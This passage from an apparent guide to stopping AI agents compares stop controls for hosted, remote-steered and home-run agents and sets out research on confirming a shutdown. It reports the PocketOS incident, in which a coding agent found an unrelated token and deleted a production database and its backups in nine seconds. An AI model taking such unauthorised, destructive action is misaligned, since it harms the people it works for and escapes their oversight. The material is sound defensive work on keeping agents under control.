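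The same can happen with email. An agent allowed to control other programs can delete messages through the Mac's Mail app, which has its own permission to use Gmail. The agent would be gone from the owner's list of linked apps, but emails would keep disappearing. The next step is then to remove the Mac's own access to the account, which the owner can also do from a phone.

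## Stopping agents that run in the cloud or are steered from a phone

When an agent runs on a company's servers, its owner can't kill the process or pull a cable. The owner can only use the company's stop controls or cut off the agent's access to the accounts it works in. Other products run the agent on a home computer and let the owner steer it from a phone, which can lose contact while the agent keeps working.

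### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent used websites on its user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent is no longer available, and ChatGPT Work has replaced it. On the web and on phones, Work runs on OpenAI's servers, where it has its own browser and can use connected apps such as Gmail.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. Ending a voice conversation may not stop the task either, because Work can continue it in text, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. In the desktop app, Work can run in the cloud or on the user's own computer. Quitting the app should end a local task, but a cloud task will continue.

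OpenAI advises users to stop a task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but it doesn't explain how to do so or what they will see once the task has stopped. ChatGPT normally shows a stop button while it is answering, but users can't tell in advance whether the button also ends actions that the cloud browser or a connected app has already started.

OpenAI has also designed Work to pause on its own and ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment. If the user is away, the task waits. This would help less with the newsletters in the Mac mini example, because emails in the trash are easy to restore and ChatGPT might not ask before moving them there.

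The user can also sign the cloud browser out of a website by clearing that site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. The user's own browser has separate cookies, so the user stays logged in there, which is an advantage over an agent that works in its owner's everyday Chrome. OpenAI doesn't say whether clearing cookies takes effect during a task. Clearing them also wouldn't help if ChatGPT was using the connected Gmail app instead of the browser, which OpenAI recommends where possible. The user would then have to disconnect the app or revoke its access at Google.

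Websites can also stop the cloud browser, and some already block automated browsers. A company administrator can turn off Work in the cloud. OpenAI says this setting controls whether people can start new cloud tasks, but doesn't mention tasks already running.

### Scheduled tasks on a company's servers

On the Mac mini, the seven o'clock job can't run while the gateway is down. But a task scheduled on a company's servers runs even if all the owner's devices are off.

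ChatGPT users can pause or delete these tasks on a page called Scheduled. Deleting a task's chat only pauses the task, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't say whether pausing or deleting a task ends a run already in progress, so a user should look for that run and stop it separately.

Asking ChatGPT to cancel a task is less reliable than using the Scheduled page, which doesn't depend on the model interpreting the request correctly. In *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about an early version of the feature, one user had repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop a daily share-price update, but it was still arriving weeks later.

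The page may also list tasks the user didn't create, such as a weekly update that ChatGPT Finances may set up automatically when the user connects a bank account. If the user has shared a task, other people may have copied it, and deleting the original doesn't delete their copies. Those copies use the other people's accounts, so they can't access the first user's mailbox.

Some ChatGPT tasks start in response to an event, such as an email arriving. OpenAI limits these to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks. If a faulty task sent one unwanted reply per run, it could send 720 in a day. But the limit applies to runs rather than actions, so a run that deleted 3,000 emails would count once.

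Anthropic offers similar tasks for its coding agent, Claude Code. Each has an on/off switch that pauses its schedule. A task can also start when another program sends it a request with a secret token, and deleting the token blocks such requests immediately. Each run is a separate session, so someone who wants to end work already under way should open that session as well as turn off the schedule. A company administrator can turn off scheduled tasks for everyone, and existing ones then stop running.

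If a user archives a run that has already succeeded, its label in the run history changes to "Cancelled". Someone who archived a run to stop it could therefore think it had been stopped, even though the agent had finished the job.

### Coding agents on the maker's servers

Claude Code can also run in a cloud session, on a virtual machine that Anthropic normally manages. The session continues after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI's Codex Cloud works the same way.

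According to Anthropic, a message sent while Claude is working waits in a queue until Claude reads it. An ordinary message asking Claude to stop may therefore be read too late, as with OpenClaw.

Users can archive or delete a session, but Anthropic presents these as ways to tidy the session list rather than as emergency stops. Deleting a session also permanently removes the record of what the agent did, which the user may need to repair any damage. According to Anthropic, archiving the cloud environment (the saved settings in which sessions run) doesn't stop sessions already running there.

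Cloud sessions end after a period of inactivity, and Anthropic then takes back the virtual machine. This ends any commands and helper agents still running on it, along with tasks scheduled inside the session. When the user reopens the session, Claude is told what was interrupted but resumes the work only if the user asks. This is better than OpenClaw's default, which is to tell the agent to carry on after a restart. The inactivity timeout isn't an emergency stop, because an agent that is doing damage is still active. Work that the agent has started on another company's service may also continue after the machine is gone.

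A feature called auto-fix can restart a session that the user thinks is over. With auto-fix on, Claude watches a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) and responds when an automatic test fails or a reviewer comments. The user can prevent this by turning off auto-fix in the pull request's menu. Claude can also post comments from the user's GitHub account, and in some projects a comment can trigger an automatic software deployment. Stopping Claude wouldn't stop a deployment that had already begun.

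Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine and has a proxy add them to the agent's requests, much like the credential broker described in the previous section. If the user withdraws Claude's access at GitHub, the agent should be unable to publish further changes, even if the session keeps running.

### Claude Code steered from a phone

With Remote Control, Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and the Claude app on a phone shows the conversation. Closing the app doesn't affect the work, but quitting Claude Code on the computer takes the session offline.

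The phone also lists the helper agents and other background tasks in the session. According to Anthropic, when the user stops one there, Claude Code stops it on the computer. This is a clear improvement on OpenClaw, where such a request goes through the model. The `/exit` command also works from the phone. However, the phone can't run commands directly on the computer. A line that begins with an exclamation mark runs as a command in Claude Code's terminal, but from a phone it goes to Claude as a message. A user who tried to kill a stray script this way would be relying on the model to do it.

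Optional security settings can make an agent harder to stop. With Trusted Devices turned on, a phone can steer a session only if the user has enrolled it and signed in within the past 18 hours. This keeps a thief with a stolen password from steering the agent. But an owner whose phone battery is dead has to sign in fully on a friend's phone and enrol it before using it to stop the agent.

Company administrators can disable Remote Control, but this may not stop the agent. In server mode, where Claude Code waits on the computer for remote connections, the program exits. An ordinary interactive session keeps running without the phone connection. An administrator who disables the feature to stop an agent could therefore leave it running and prevent its user from stopping it from their phone.

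OpenAI's equivalent is Remote. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* explains how to start tasks on a computer, approve actions and review results, but doesn't mention stopping. Anthropic's Dispatch, an older way of giving a desktop agent work from a phone, is closed to new users. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* tells Dispatch users to know how to disconnect it or revoke its access quickly, but doesn't explain how. Dispatch also reports the outcome of a task instead of showing every step, so users may take longer to notice a mistake.

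### When the phone loses contact

If the phone loses contact with the computer, the Claude app may show "Remote Control disconnected" or "Can't reach". Anthropic warns that neither message tells the user whether Claude is still working. That depends on which connection has failed:

| What fails | Can the agent still work? | Can the owner command it from the phone? |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's signal | Yes | No, until the signal returns |
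| The home internet connection | Only through commands already running on the computer | No |
| The link between the computer and the Remote Control service | Yes, if it can still reach the model | No, and someone may have to restore the link at the computer |
| The computer goes to sleep | No, but it may resume when the computer wakes | No |

Losing the Remote Control link is the most troublesome failure, because the agent can keep making decisions while nobody can reach it from a distance. This could happen if a VPN or firewall blocks the Remote Control connection but allows requests to the model. Claude Code keeps trying for up to three minutes and then disconnects. To reconnect, someone has to type `/remote-control` on the computer. An owner in town would again have to make the 20-minute journey home, unless revoking the agent's access to Gmail was enough.

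The danger of a lost connection depends largely on the permissions the owner has already given. Claude Code keeps a permission request open until someone answers it, so an agent that has to ask before each batch of deletions will stop at its next request and wait. If the owner has told it to go ahead without asking, it can keep deleting.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* stated that the process would exit, ending the session, if the computer was offline for more than about ten minutes. Now this applies only in server mode, and an interactive session keeps trying to reconnect for as long as the outage lasts. The change suits someone at the computer, who doesn't want a network fault to end their work, but it removes a useful safeguard for someone away from it. Even the old rule wouldn't have helped when only the phone was offline, because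 the computer would still have been connected.

Messaging the agent to check whether it is running can also backfire. If a session in server mode has crashed, a message from the phone makes Claude Code start serving it again.

OpenAI's *Remote connections* describes a set-up in which a phone connects to a Mac, and the Mac connects to a third machine where Codex does the work. If the Mac goes to sleep, the phone loses access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the work on the third machine also stops.

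The owner may not know which machine to switch off. In *Codex remote from different machine*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user aiuser098098098 reported that a Mac Studio was listed as connected while new chats ran on a MacBook Air. Unplugging the Mac Studio wouldn't have stopped those chats.

Someone at home can unplug the right computer, but may not be able to stop the agent from a phone. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a similar remote control, and GitHub lets only the account that started a session view or steer it.

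### OpenClaw on a rented server

When OpenClaw's gateway runs on a rented server, closing your laptop has no effect on the agent. OpenClaw calls the gateway's machine "where the agent lives".

The owner can send `/stop` in the chat or log in to the server over SSH and stop the gateway's service, as on a Mac mini. If the server is rented, the hosting company usually also provides a web page where the owner can switch it off from anywhere, much like unplugging a computer.

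Suppose the Mac mini's agent ran on such a server. The owner takes five minutes to notice the deletions and two minutes to log in to the hosting company's website and switch off the server. By then the agent has deleted 700 emails, compared with 2,600 if the owner had to go home to an unprepared Mac mini. The owner needs to choose "power off" rather than "reboot", because the process supervisor normally restarts the gateway when the server boots.

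This switch also has weaknesses. If the hosting company emails a login code, an agent with access to the owner's email may delete it before the owner can read it. One gateway can host several agents, a setup OpenClaw recommends for most owners, and switching off the server stops them all. A command the agent has already started on a connected home computer may keep running after the server is off. The hosting company can also switch off the server, but it has little reason to notice that an agent is deleting someone's newsletters.

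### How the products compare

In this table, "not stated" means that the maker's instructions don't answer the question. The product may still do the right thing.

| | ChatGPT Work in the cloud | Claude Code cloud session | Claude Code with Remote Control | OpenClaw on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does closing the window or losing the connection stop the work? | No | No | Closing the phone app doesn't; in server mode, the program exits after about 10 minutes offline | No |
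| Does a stop end helper agents? | Not stated | Not stated for a manual stop; expiry after inactivity ends them | The user can stop each one from the phone; not stated whether stopping the main task ends them all | `/stop` ends those started from the same chat; switching off the server ends all those on it |
| Does a stop end scheduled tasks? | Not stated; the user can pause or delete them separately | Cloud tasks have their own switch; expiry ends those scheduled inside the session | Tasks in Anthropic's cloud continue; not stated for others | `/stop` doesn't; they can't run while the server is off |
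| Who else can stop it? | OpenAI; a website can block the browser; not stated whether an administrator can end a running task | Anthropic; an administrator can stop scheduled tasks | Anyone at the computer; Anthropic, by refusing access to the model | The hosting company; the model provider, unless the agent has another model |
| What confirms the stop? | Not stated | Not stated for a running session; "Cancelled" in the task history can also mean an archived success | Not stated; "disconnected" doesn't mean stopped | A reply to `/stop`; usually the server's status on the hosting company's page |

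The commercial products are weakest in the row on confirmation. A user needs to know that the agent has stopped, but the labels often describe something else, such as the connection or the state of a conversation. Developers have the same problem with Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents that developers build. Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that a session can be "idle" while part of its work is still open.

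### A stop from anywhere or a stop at the machine

The owner can stop a hosted agent from anywhere, but only while the company's controls work. If the company's app fails and its agents keep running, the owner has no machine to unplug. The owner of a local agent can always turn off the machine, but may be 20 minutes away from it.

For harm to an online account, where the agent runs matters less than whether the owner knows how to revoke its access. Suppose a hosted agent is deleting about 100 emails a minute and the company's stop button doesn't work. If the owner notices after five minutes, spends a minute on the button and another minute revoking the agent's access at Google, the owner loses about 700 emails. The owner of the Mac mini can also revoke access at Google, and would lose about 600.

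Where an agent runs matters a great deal for files on a home computer, which revocation doesn't protect. A hosted agent can't reach those files unless the owner connects it to the computer. For example, cloud sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can use local files only while the Claude desktop app is open and connected, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Closing the app protects the files, although the session continues and can still use online accounts.

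For a user who is often out, a hosted agent is therefore probably easier to stop than one on an unprepared Mac mini, provided the user knows how to revoke the agent's access to accounts. The Mac mini is better for someone who is usually at home and wants to be certain the agent has stopped, because the machine can't do anything more once its power is off.

Some users can no longer choose to run tasks locally. Anthropic is introducing a version of its app that combines chat and Cowork, and in that version tasks run only in the cloud.

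## Checking that nothing is left running

The owner of the Mac mini can't be sure that the agent has stopped, even if the agent has confirmed `/stop`, the gateway's process is gone, and Google no longer lists the agent among the account's linked apps. The agent may have left behind work that can continue regardless of all three.

Zhu and Wang explain why none of these signs proves that everything has stopped. A confirmed cancellation shows only that a service accepted the request or tried to carry it out, so work already under way may continue, as it did in Khan's tests. A process that has exited may have started tasks on other machines. Before a token was revoked, the agent may have used it to create another credential or to start a job that never checks the token again.

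### Three successful stops and a late booking

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which all three stops succeed and the agent's work still goes ahead. They state it in general terms, but a hotel booking fits it well:

1. The agent reserves a room through a booking company and sends a message asking the company to confirm the reservation and charge the owner's card.
2. The company's queue accepts the message and stores it.
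3. The owner cancels the task and receives a confirmation.
4. The owner revokes the token that the agent used to make the reservation.
5. The owner ends the agent's process and checks that it is gone.
6. A worker program at the booking company takes the message from the queue and completes the booking.

At step 6, the worker needs neither the agent nor the token, because the company has already accepted the request. Shutting down the worker would prevent the booking, but it could also cancel bookings that other people want. A good remedy has to end one agent's work without affecting anyone else's.

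*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found similar gaps in real software. Kafka and NATS are systems that companies use to pass messages between programs. In Kafka, Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after it had passed the permission check, then withdrew the permission and waited until every server had applied the change. When the request resumed, Kafka still accepted it. NATS can report no stored or pending messages while a program is still acting on one it has already received, so an empty queue is weak evidence that work has stopped. Santos-Grueiro chose these cases for their variety, so they don't show how common the problem is.

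For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro built a gate that blocks new requests and delays the confirmation until earlier requests have finished. The gate prevented early confirmation for the type of request tested, without blocking unrelated requests.

### Making every service refuse

Zhu and Wang's remedy coordinates the stop across many services:

1. A central record marks the agent's permission as ended. From then on, nobody can issue new credentials under it.
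2. Each service the agent could use marks its own cut-off point and refuses any later request that relies on the old permission.
3. Each service accounts for the requests it accepted before its cut-off, with a receipt for each.
4. The system matches every message between services with what became of it: accepted, refused or expired.

The services can't all mark their cut-off at the same instant, because the news takes time to reach them. A request may therefore get to a service after step 1 but before that service reaches step 2. The service may accept the request, but has to include it in the receipts.

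Step 4 catches messages in transit. Suppose one service sends a message and then reports that it has no work left, while another reports the same just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but the message can still start new work.

A shared worker can continue only if someone else's current permission covers the same task. The system has to authorise the task again under that permission, because otherwise the agent could keep its work running by relabelling it.

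The owner of the Mac mini can roughly cover the first two steps for Gmail by removing the agent's access at Google. The owner has nothing comparable to the last two steps.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The check in Zhu and Wang's protocol ends in one of three verdicts. "Stopped" requires complete evidence from every service. "Not stopped" requires evidence of only one specific thing that is still live, such as an unaccounted-for message, even if other evidence is missing. "Cannot tell" applies when a service doesn't respond, its records conflict, or outsiders have no way to inspect it.

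Zhu and Wang show why a checker should not change "cannot tell" to "stopped" after a long silence. If a service reveals nothing about its pending work, it looks the same from outside whether it has none or has one delayed action waiting. With only this evidence, any checker will sometimes report "stopped" when an action is still waiting, or sometimes fail to report that a service has stopped.

The owner of the Mac mini would see no activity from eight in the evening until seven the next morning even if the inbox job were still scheduled. Waiting helps only when there is a known deadline. For example, Google's access tokens last an hour, so a token that survived revocation would stop working after that.

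Abak (2026) points out in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a draft proposal for internet engineers, that a record of sending a stop command doesn't show that the command arrived or took effect. A missing confirmation also doesn't show that the command failed to arrive.

### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang tested their design on a single computer. A worker program scheduled an action, confirmed receiving a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway. A second program simulated the service that could accept or refuse the action.

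| Measures in place | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancellation, and no new authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, no new authority, and the service refuses old authority | 2 | Refused both times |
| The service refuses old authority, and the system has restarted | 1 | Refused |
| The service refuses old authority, and a process still has data from before the stop | 1 | Refused |

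The order of events was the same in the first three rows, so the service's refusal caused the difference in outcome. The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reuse a certificate. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang expected. They also wrote a separate checking program, which gave the same results for all 17 and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified.

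These results show that the program follows its design, but Zhu and Wang didn't test any outside service. The guarantee covers only services on a list drawn up beforehand, and each must be able to report its pending work and reject requests made under old authority. If the agent has gained access to a service that isn't on the list, the certificate doesn't rule out work still running there.

A certificate also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Emails the agent deleted before the cut-off stay deleted until the owner restores them. If the agent has sent private information to someone, no later correction can take it back, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes.

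Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, is about how to judge the evidence. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee sorts the evidence into four kinds (authority, execution, commitment and operational state) and checks it against a definition of "closed" written in advance. Zhu and Wang's protocol carries out the shutdown and collects evidence that a method like Lee's could check. The commitment category is useful for home users, who may think of permissions and processes but forget a hotel booking the agent made.

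### A check for home users

A home user can't collect receipts from every service but can check most of the places where leftover work could remain. The table adapts Zhu and Wang's list to the Mac mini. A webhook is a web address that one program can use to notify another and so start it working.

| What to look for | Where to look | What may still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes | Activity Monitor, showing all processes | A script with an unfamiliar name |
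| Login items | The login items page in System Settings, the LaunchAgents folders, and the command `crontab -l` | An item with a harmless-looking name |
| Scheduled jobs | `openclaw automations list`, and the heartbeat's checklist | Jobs the agent created on other services |
| Webhooks | OpenClaw's settings, and the settings of connected services | Webhooks on services the owner has forgotten |
| Mail rules and forwarding | Gmail's settings, on the website | What has happened to emails already forwarded |
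| Connected apps | The linked apps page of each account | Copies of credentials that the agent has passed on |
| Bot tokens | BotFather in Telegram | Messages waiting for the bot |
| Helper agents elsewhere | `openclaw tasks list`, and the task pages of other agent services | Helpers started by another company's agent |
| Recent account activity | The trash and sent folders, the account's list of devices, and bank statements | Requests a service has accepted but not yet carried out |

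The owner should do this while the agent's access to accounts is still off, so that anything they miss can do less harm.

Mail rules are easy to overlook. An agent that can change Gmail's settings could create a filter that deletes every future email from a particular sender. Google applies filters on its own servers, so the filter would keep deleting emails even after the owner unplugged the Mac mini and revoked the agent's access. Automatic forwarding would also continue. Gmail's phone app doesn't have a page for filters, so the owner has to check them on the website.

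Telegram also keeps messages for up to 24 hours if the bot hasn't collected them, so an instruction sent while the gateway was down may arrive when the gateway restarts. The owner should delete old instructions to the bot from the chat as a precaution, but this may not remove them from the queue.

OpenClaw has several lists, and none is complete. The task list covers helper agents and scheduled runs, but OpenClaw's *Automation* explains that the heartbeat never creates a task record. An agent that checks the inbox every half hour could therefore be missing from the list. OpenClaw can also run scripts, called hooks, in response to events such as a gateway start. Even `/stop` can trigger one, so an owner who has installed hooks should review them with `openclaw hooks`.

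According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, a scheduled job can contain a command or a script. Such a job doesn't need the model, so it could run even after the owner has deleted every model key. A webhook or a new email in Gmail can also start the agent, even when no jobs are scheduled.

The owner can't inspect everything in the table's last column. For instance, Google doesn't show its users a list of requests it is still processing, and nobody can search the whole internet for copies of a key. The verdict for these items is "cannot tell". The owner should replace any key or password the agent could have copied, even without evidence that it did, so that services refuse requests made with the old ones.

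Payments need particular care. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that a service may block a repeated request without reporting whether the original went through. An agent that gets no answer may also change the request, split it into parts or try another tool. The owner should therefore check bank statements for similar payments as well as identical ones.

### What the agent remembers

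Before restarting the agent, the owner should also check its standing instructions, which OpenClaw gives the model at the start of every session. They are usually in a file called `AGENTS.md`. If that file still tells the agent to clear out old newsletters, starting a new conversation won't remove that instruction.

Deleting a bad instruction is safer than adding a correction. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five agent memory systems that mark outdated information as invalid but keep it. They gave each system a withdrawn policy and its replacement, then tried nine scenarios with nine models. None of the systems enforced the withdrawal by default. The old policy ranked above the new one and led agents to take the unsafe action.

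Similarly, the *Decommission* page of the Australian government's technical standard for AI tells agencies to shut down the agent's processes and deal with its data, memory, tools and logs. A home user who wants to keep the agent can remove only the instructions that caused the trouble.

### The seven o'clock job

Suppose the owner of the Mac mini is in town and removes the agent's access to Gmail six minutes after the deletions begin. About 600 emails are gone. The owner also sends `/stop`, which ends the main run and the archive helper. At eight in the evening, back home, they stop the gateway and find no stray processes, so all three encouraging signs are present.

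The owner restores the emails from the trash, reconnects Gmail and starts the gateway again. Suppose nothing else goes wrong that evening. At seven the next morning, the scheduled job starts, and the agent again mistakes ordinary emails for newsletters. If the owner looks at the phone at half past seven:

30 minutes × 100 emails a minute = 3,000 emails

That is five times the first loss, from a job that was doing nothing when the owner checked for running processes.

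The job survived because OpenClaw keeps its schedule on disk. `openclaw automations list` would have shown it, and the owner could have disabled it before reconnecting Gmail. The owner may have to start the gateway to use the list, so they should keep Gmail disconnected and sign the agent out of any browser where it could open the mailbox.

A job may still exist even if it doesn't run on time. CoClaw's *Cron* (2026), an unofficial troubleshooting guide, describes faulty OpenClaw versions in which jobs ran only when the gateway started or restarted. Hermes gives its owner better evidence because, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, if a recurring job misses its time because of a restart, Hermes either runs it or records why it skipped it.

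The owner can test for a forgotten job by leaving the gateway on overnight with Gmail still disconnected, so that an inbox job would produce an error instead of deleting 500 emails. OpenClaw creates a task record for every scheduled run, so running `openclaw tasks list` at five past seven should show whether anything started.

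## Setting up an agent so that it can be stopped quickly

If an agent is deleting 100 emails a minute, an owner who spends two minutes deciding how to stop it loses another 200. It is better to decide beforehand, when there is time to compare the methods and install the ones that need preparation.

### The methods side by side

The table covers the hybrid agent on the Mac mini when the owner is in town with a phone in hand. The email counts include the 500 that disappear in the five minutes before the owner notices. Delays marked "Est." are estimates, and the rest come from Google, Leon's tests and OpenClaw's documentation.

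| Method | Time to reach | Time to take effect | What keeps running | Must the agent program cooperate? | Skill and preparation | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/stop` in Telegram | 0.5 min (est.) | Seconds (est.) | The gateway, background commands, scheduled jobs | Yes | Knowing the exact command | 550, if it works |
| Smart plug | 0.5 min (est.) | At once (est.) | Nothing on the Mac | No | Little skill; plug installed beforehand | 550 |
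| Removing Gmail access at Google | 1 min (est.) | A few seconds (Google) | The gateway, work on local files, browser sessions | No | Finding the right page | 600 |
| Blocking the Mac at the router | 1 min (est.) | At once (est.) | The gateway, work on local files | No | Router app set up beforehand | 600 |
| Stopping the service by remote login | 1.5 min (est.) | Up to 12 seconds (OpenClaw) | Durable and detached commands | No | Most skill and most preparation | 650–670 |
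| Deleting a newer Gemini key | 1 min (est.) | 1 min (Leon) | The gateway, running scripts, any fallback model | No | Finding the right page | 700 |
| Deleting an older Google key | 1 min (est.) | 8–23 min (Leon) | The same | No | The same | 1,400–2,900 |
| Going home after a failed message | 21 min (est.) | At once (est.) | Nothing, if the owner cuts the power | No | None | 2,600 |

Apart from the last two rows, the methods differ by at most 150 emails. With any of them, alerting the owner after one minute instead of five would save 400 emails.

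### What to do first

`/stop` is the fastest method that needs no preparation, but it can fail. If it works, the owner loses 550 emails. If it fails and the owner then removes the agent's access to Gmail, the total is 650. Going to Google first costs 600 either way. If p is the chance that `/stop` works, sending it first is better on average when:

550p + 650(1 − p) < 600, so p > 0.5

The chance is probably above one half when the agent is deleting emails in small batches, and lower when it has launched a script. The owner can't tell which from the phone, so it makes sense to send the command and go on to Google without waiting for a reply. The whole order is:

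1. Send `/stop` as a message by itself.
2. Remove the agent's access to the account where the damage is happening, and end any browser session it can use there. If it is deleting files on the Mac, cut the power instead. If it is spending money, freeze the card in the bank's app.
3. Stop the gateway by remote login. If the Mac doesn't respond within a minute, switch off the smart plug.
4. If neither is available, delete every model key the agent can use, then go home and pull the plug.
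5. Check for leftover work before reconnecting anything.

The smart plug would save more emails than a failed `/stop`. An abrupt power cut is justified to save family photos, but not to save emails, which are easy to restore from the trash.

### A deletion that took nine seconds

No order of steps helps if the damage is done before anyone notices. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion "took 9 seconds" in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces in part. Some accounts give the date as April 25, which seems to be when Crane wrote the post, because it starts with "Yesterday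 afternoon."

An account on bubbles.town describes how it happened:

1. The agent was working in a test copy of the system when a login failed.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
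4. It sent one request. Railway didn't ask for confirmation.
5. The volume disappeared, along with the backups that Railway stored on it.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in 9 seconds, so an owner who noticed after five minutes would have been too late. Even someone watching the screen would have had nothing to interrupt, because the agent needed only a single request. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway later said it had recovered the data and repaired the old interface the agent had used.

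### Limits that act in advance

PocketOS got its data back because a deletion at Railway turned out not to be final. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions that Railway has since added a delay before deletions. Gmail similarly keeps deleted emails in the trash for 30 days. As long as the agent can't empty the trash, the owner has a month to notice a mistaken deletion instead of a few minutes.

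Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. A backup drive that is always plugged into the Mac mini has the same weakness as PocketOS's backups, because the agent may be able to erase it. The owner can unplug the drive between backups, or use an online backup service whose login isn't on the Mac.

A rate cap limits how much an agent can do in a given time. With a cap of 50 deletions an hour, an owner who notices after an hour loses 50 emails instead of 6,000. But deleting 3,000 newsletters the owner doesn't want would take 60 hours. A low cap that the owner raises for big jobs is a reasonable compromise, though it gives less protection during the kind of job that went wrong here. Something outside the agent, such as a credential broker or a gate like Khan's SoundGate, has to enforce the cap.

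The cap also has to count what the agent can damage, such as the number of emails deleted, and not only its steps or requests. Hemingway (2026) tests a limit of 50 steps per run in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*. Under that limit, the agent on the Mac mini could still delete 2,500 emails if it deleted 50 at each step. At PocketOS, even a cap of one request would not have prevented the damage.

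Spending limits are useful for stopping slow, expensive failures. Hemingway retells a developer's story of four agents that ran for eleven days, two of them passing messages back and forth, while every health check passed. Someone finally noticed the $47,000 invoice. The agents had spent about $4,270 a day on average, so a strictly enforced $100 limit would have stopped them after about 34 minutes. The story is second-hand, but it shows how an owner could miss a fault for days because nothing visibly breaks.

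### What an emergency stop on a machine has to do

Factory machines have long had emergency stops, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, sets out how they should work. A person triggers the stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protections such as fire suppression. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the switch, and the reset alone must not restart it.

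The standard doesn't cover software agents, but it makes a useful yardstick for the Mac mini:

| Stop | Always available? | Overrides everything? | Stays stopped? | Can the owner reset it without restarting the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/stop` | Only while the gateway and Telegram work | Not background commands | No; a new message or scheduled job starts another run | There is nothing to reset |
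| Stopping the service with `--disable` | Only if the owner can log in to the Mac | Not durable or detached commands | Yes, unless the Mac app restarts it | No; the interrupted job may resume |
| Smart plug | Only while the home internet works | Yes, on the Mac | Yes | Only with automatic login off |
| Removing Gmail access | While the owner can log in to Google | Only for access through that grant | Yes, until the owner reconnects it | No; a waiting job can use the restored access |

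None of them passes every test. The last column is the most worrying, because an owner who has stopped the agent may think the danger is over. When OpenClaw restarts, it tells the agent to continue interrupted work, which is the opposite of what ISO requires of a machine. It would be safer to start with all jobs paused and let the owner choose which to resume.

ISO also wants people to be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. A home user often has to consider them, because unplugging the Mac stops their other programs and deleting a model key breaks everything else that uses it. If the agent has its own computer and key, the user has less reason to hesitate.

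Finally, the standard doesn't allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards. PocketOS is a good argument for applying the same rule to agents.

### A stop button added to OpenClaw

Kintupercy's *DeadClaw* is a free add-on advertised with the line "One tap. Everything stops." The owner can trigger it from a chat message, a red button in OpenClaw's browser interface or a shortcut on the phone's home screen. All three run a script on the computer. The script sends the agent's processes a signal asking them to exit, then one that forces them to. It also stops OpenClaw's containers and pauses the service in launchd or systemd so that the gateway doesn't restart immediately.

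The script is sound, but all three buttons depend on the program they are meant to stop. The phone shortcut only sends a chat message, which OpenClaw has to receive. The trigger words are in a skill file, which OpenClaw uses to give the model extra instructions, so the model probably has to read the message and run the script itself. The message may then have to wait for a running command to finish. `/stop` doesn't have to wait, so it is better than the emergency button in this case.

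An owner can avoid the problem by running DeadClaw's script over remote login, for example from an iPhone shortcut. The script still looks only for processes and containers with OpenClaw's names, so it could miss a detached script with a different name.

DeadClaw's watchdog is more useful because it doesn't depend on the owner noticing a problem. It runs separately from the gateway, checks once a minute and triggers the script if an agent has run for more than 30 minutes or used more than 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in under ten minutes. Suppose the Mac mini's agent calls the model every 30 seconds and uses 5,000 tokens each time. It reaches the token limit after five minutes, and the watchdog stops it by the sixth, after about 600 emails, which is as good as an attentive owner would do.

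A script that deletes emails without calling the model uses no tokens, so the watchdog might act only at the 30-minute limit, after 3,000 emails have been deleted, or miss the script altogether. The limit would also kill any job the owner wanted that took longer than half an hour, unless the owner raised the limit.

### OpenShell and Sentry

Nvidia puts the controls outside the agent from the start. Its *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a control "the agent can decline to invoke" is not effective. DeadClaw's chat trigger fails that test because the agent can decline to invoke it.

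Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes a free program that runs the agent inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that the agent and any script it writes or launches can reach. A supervisor outside the agent checks each network request against the owner's rules and adds the real password or key only if the request is allowed, so the program also works as a credential broker. For some kinds of traffic, the rules can let the agent read from a service but not change anything in it, so an agent could read a mailbox without being able to delete anything.

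The owner can change the rules while the agent is running, or delete the whole sandbox with one command. Either should also work on detached scripts, which would make OpenShell a better off switch than anything OpenClaw has by itself.

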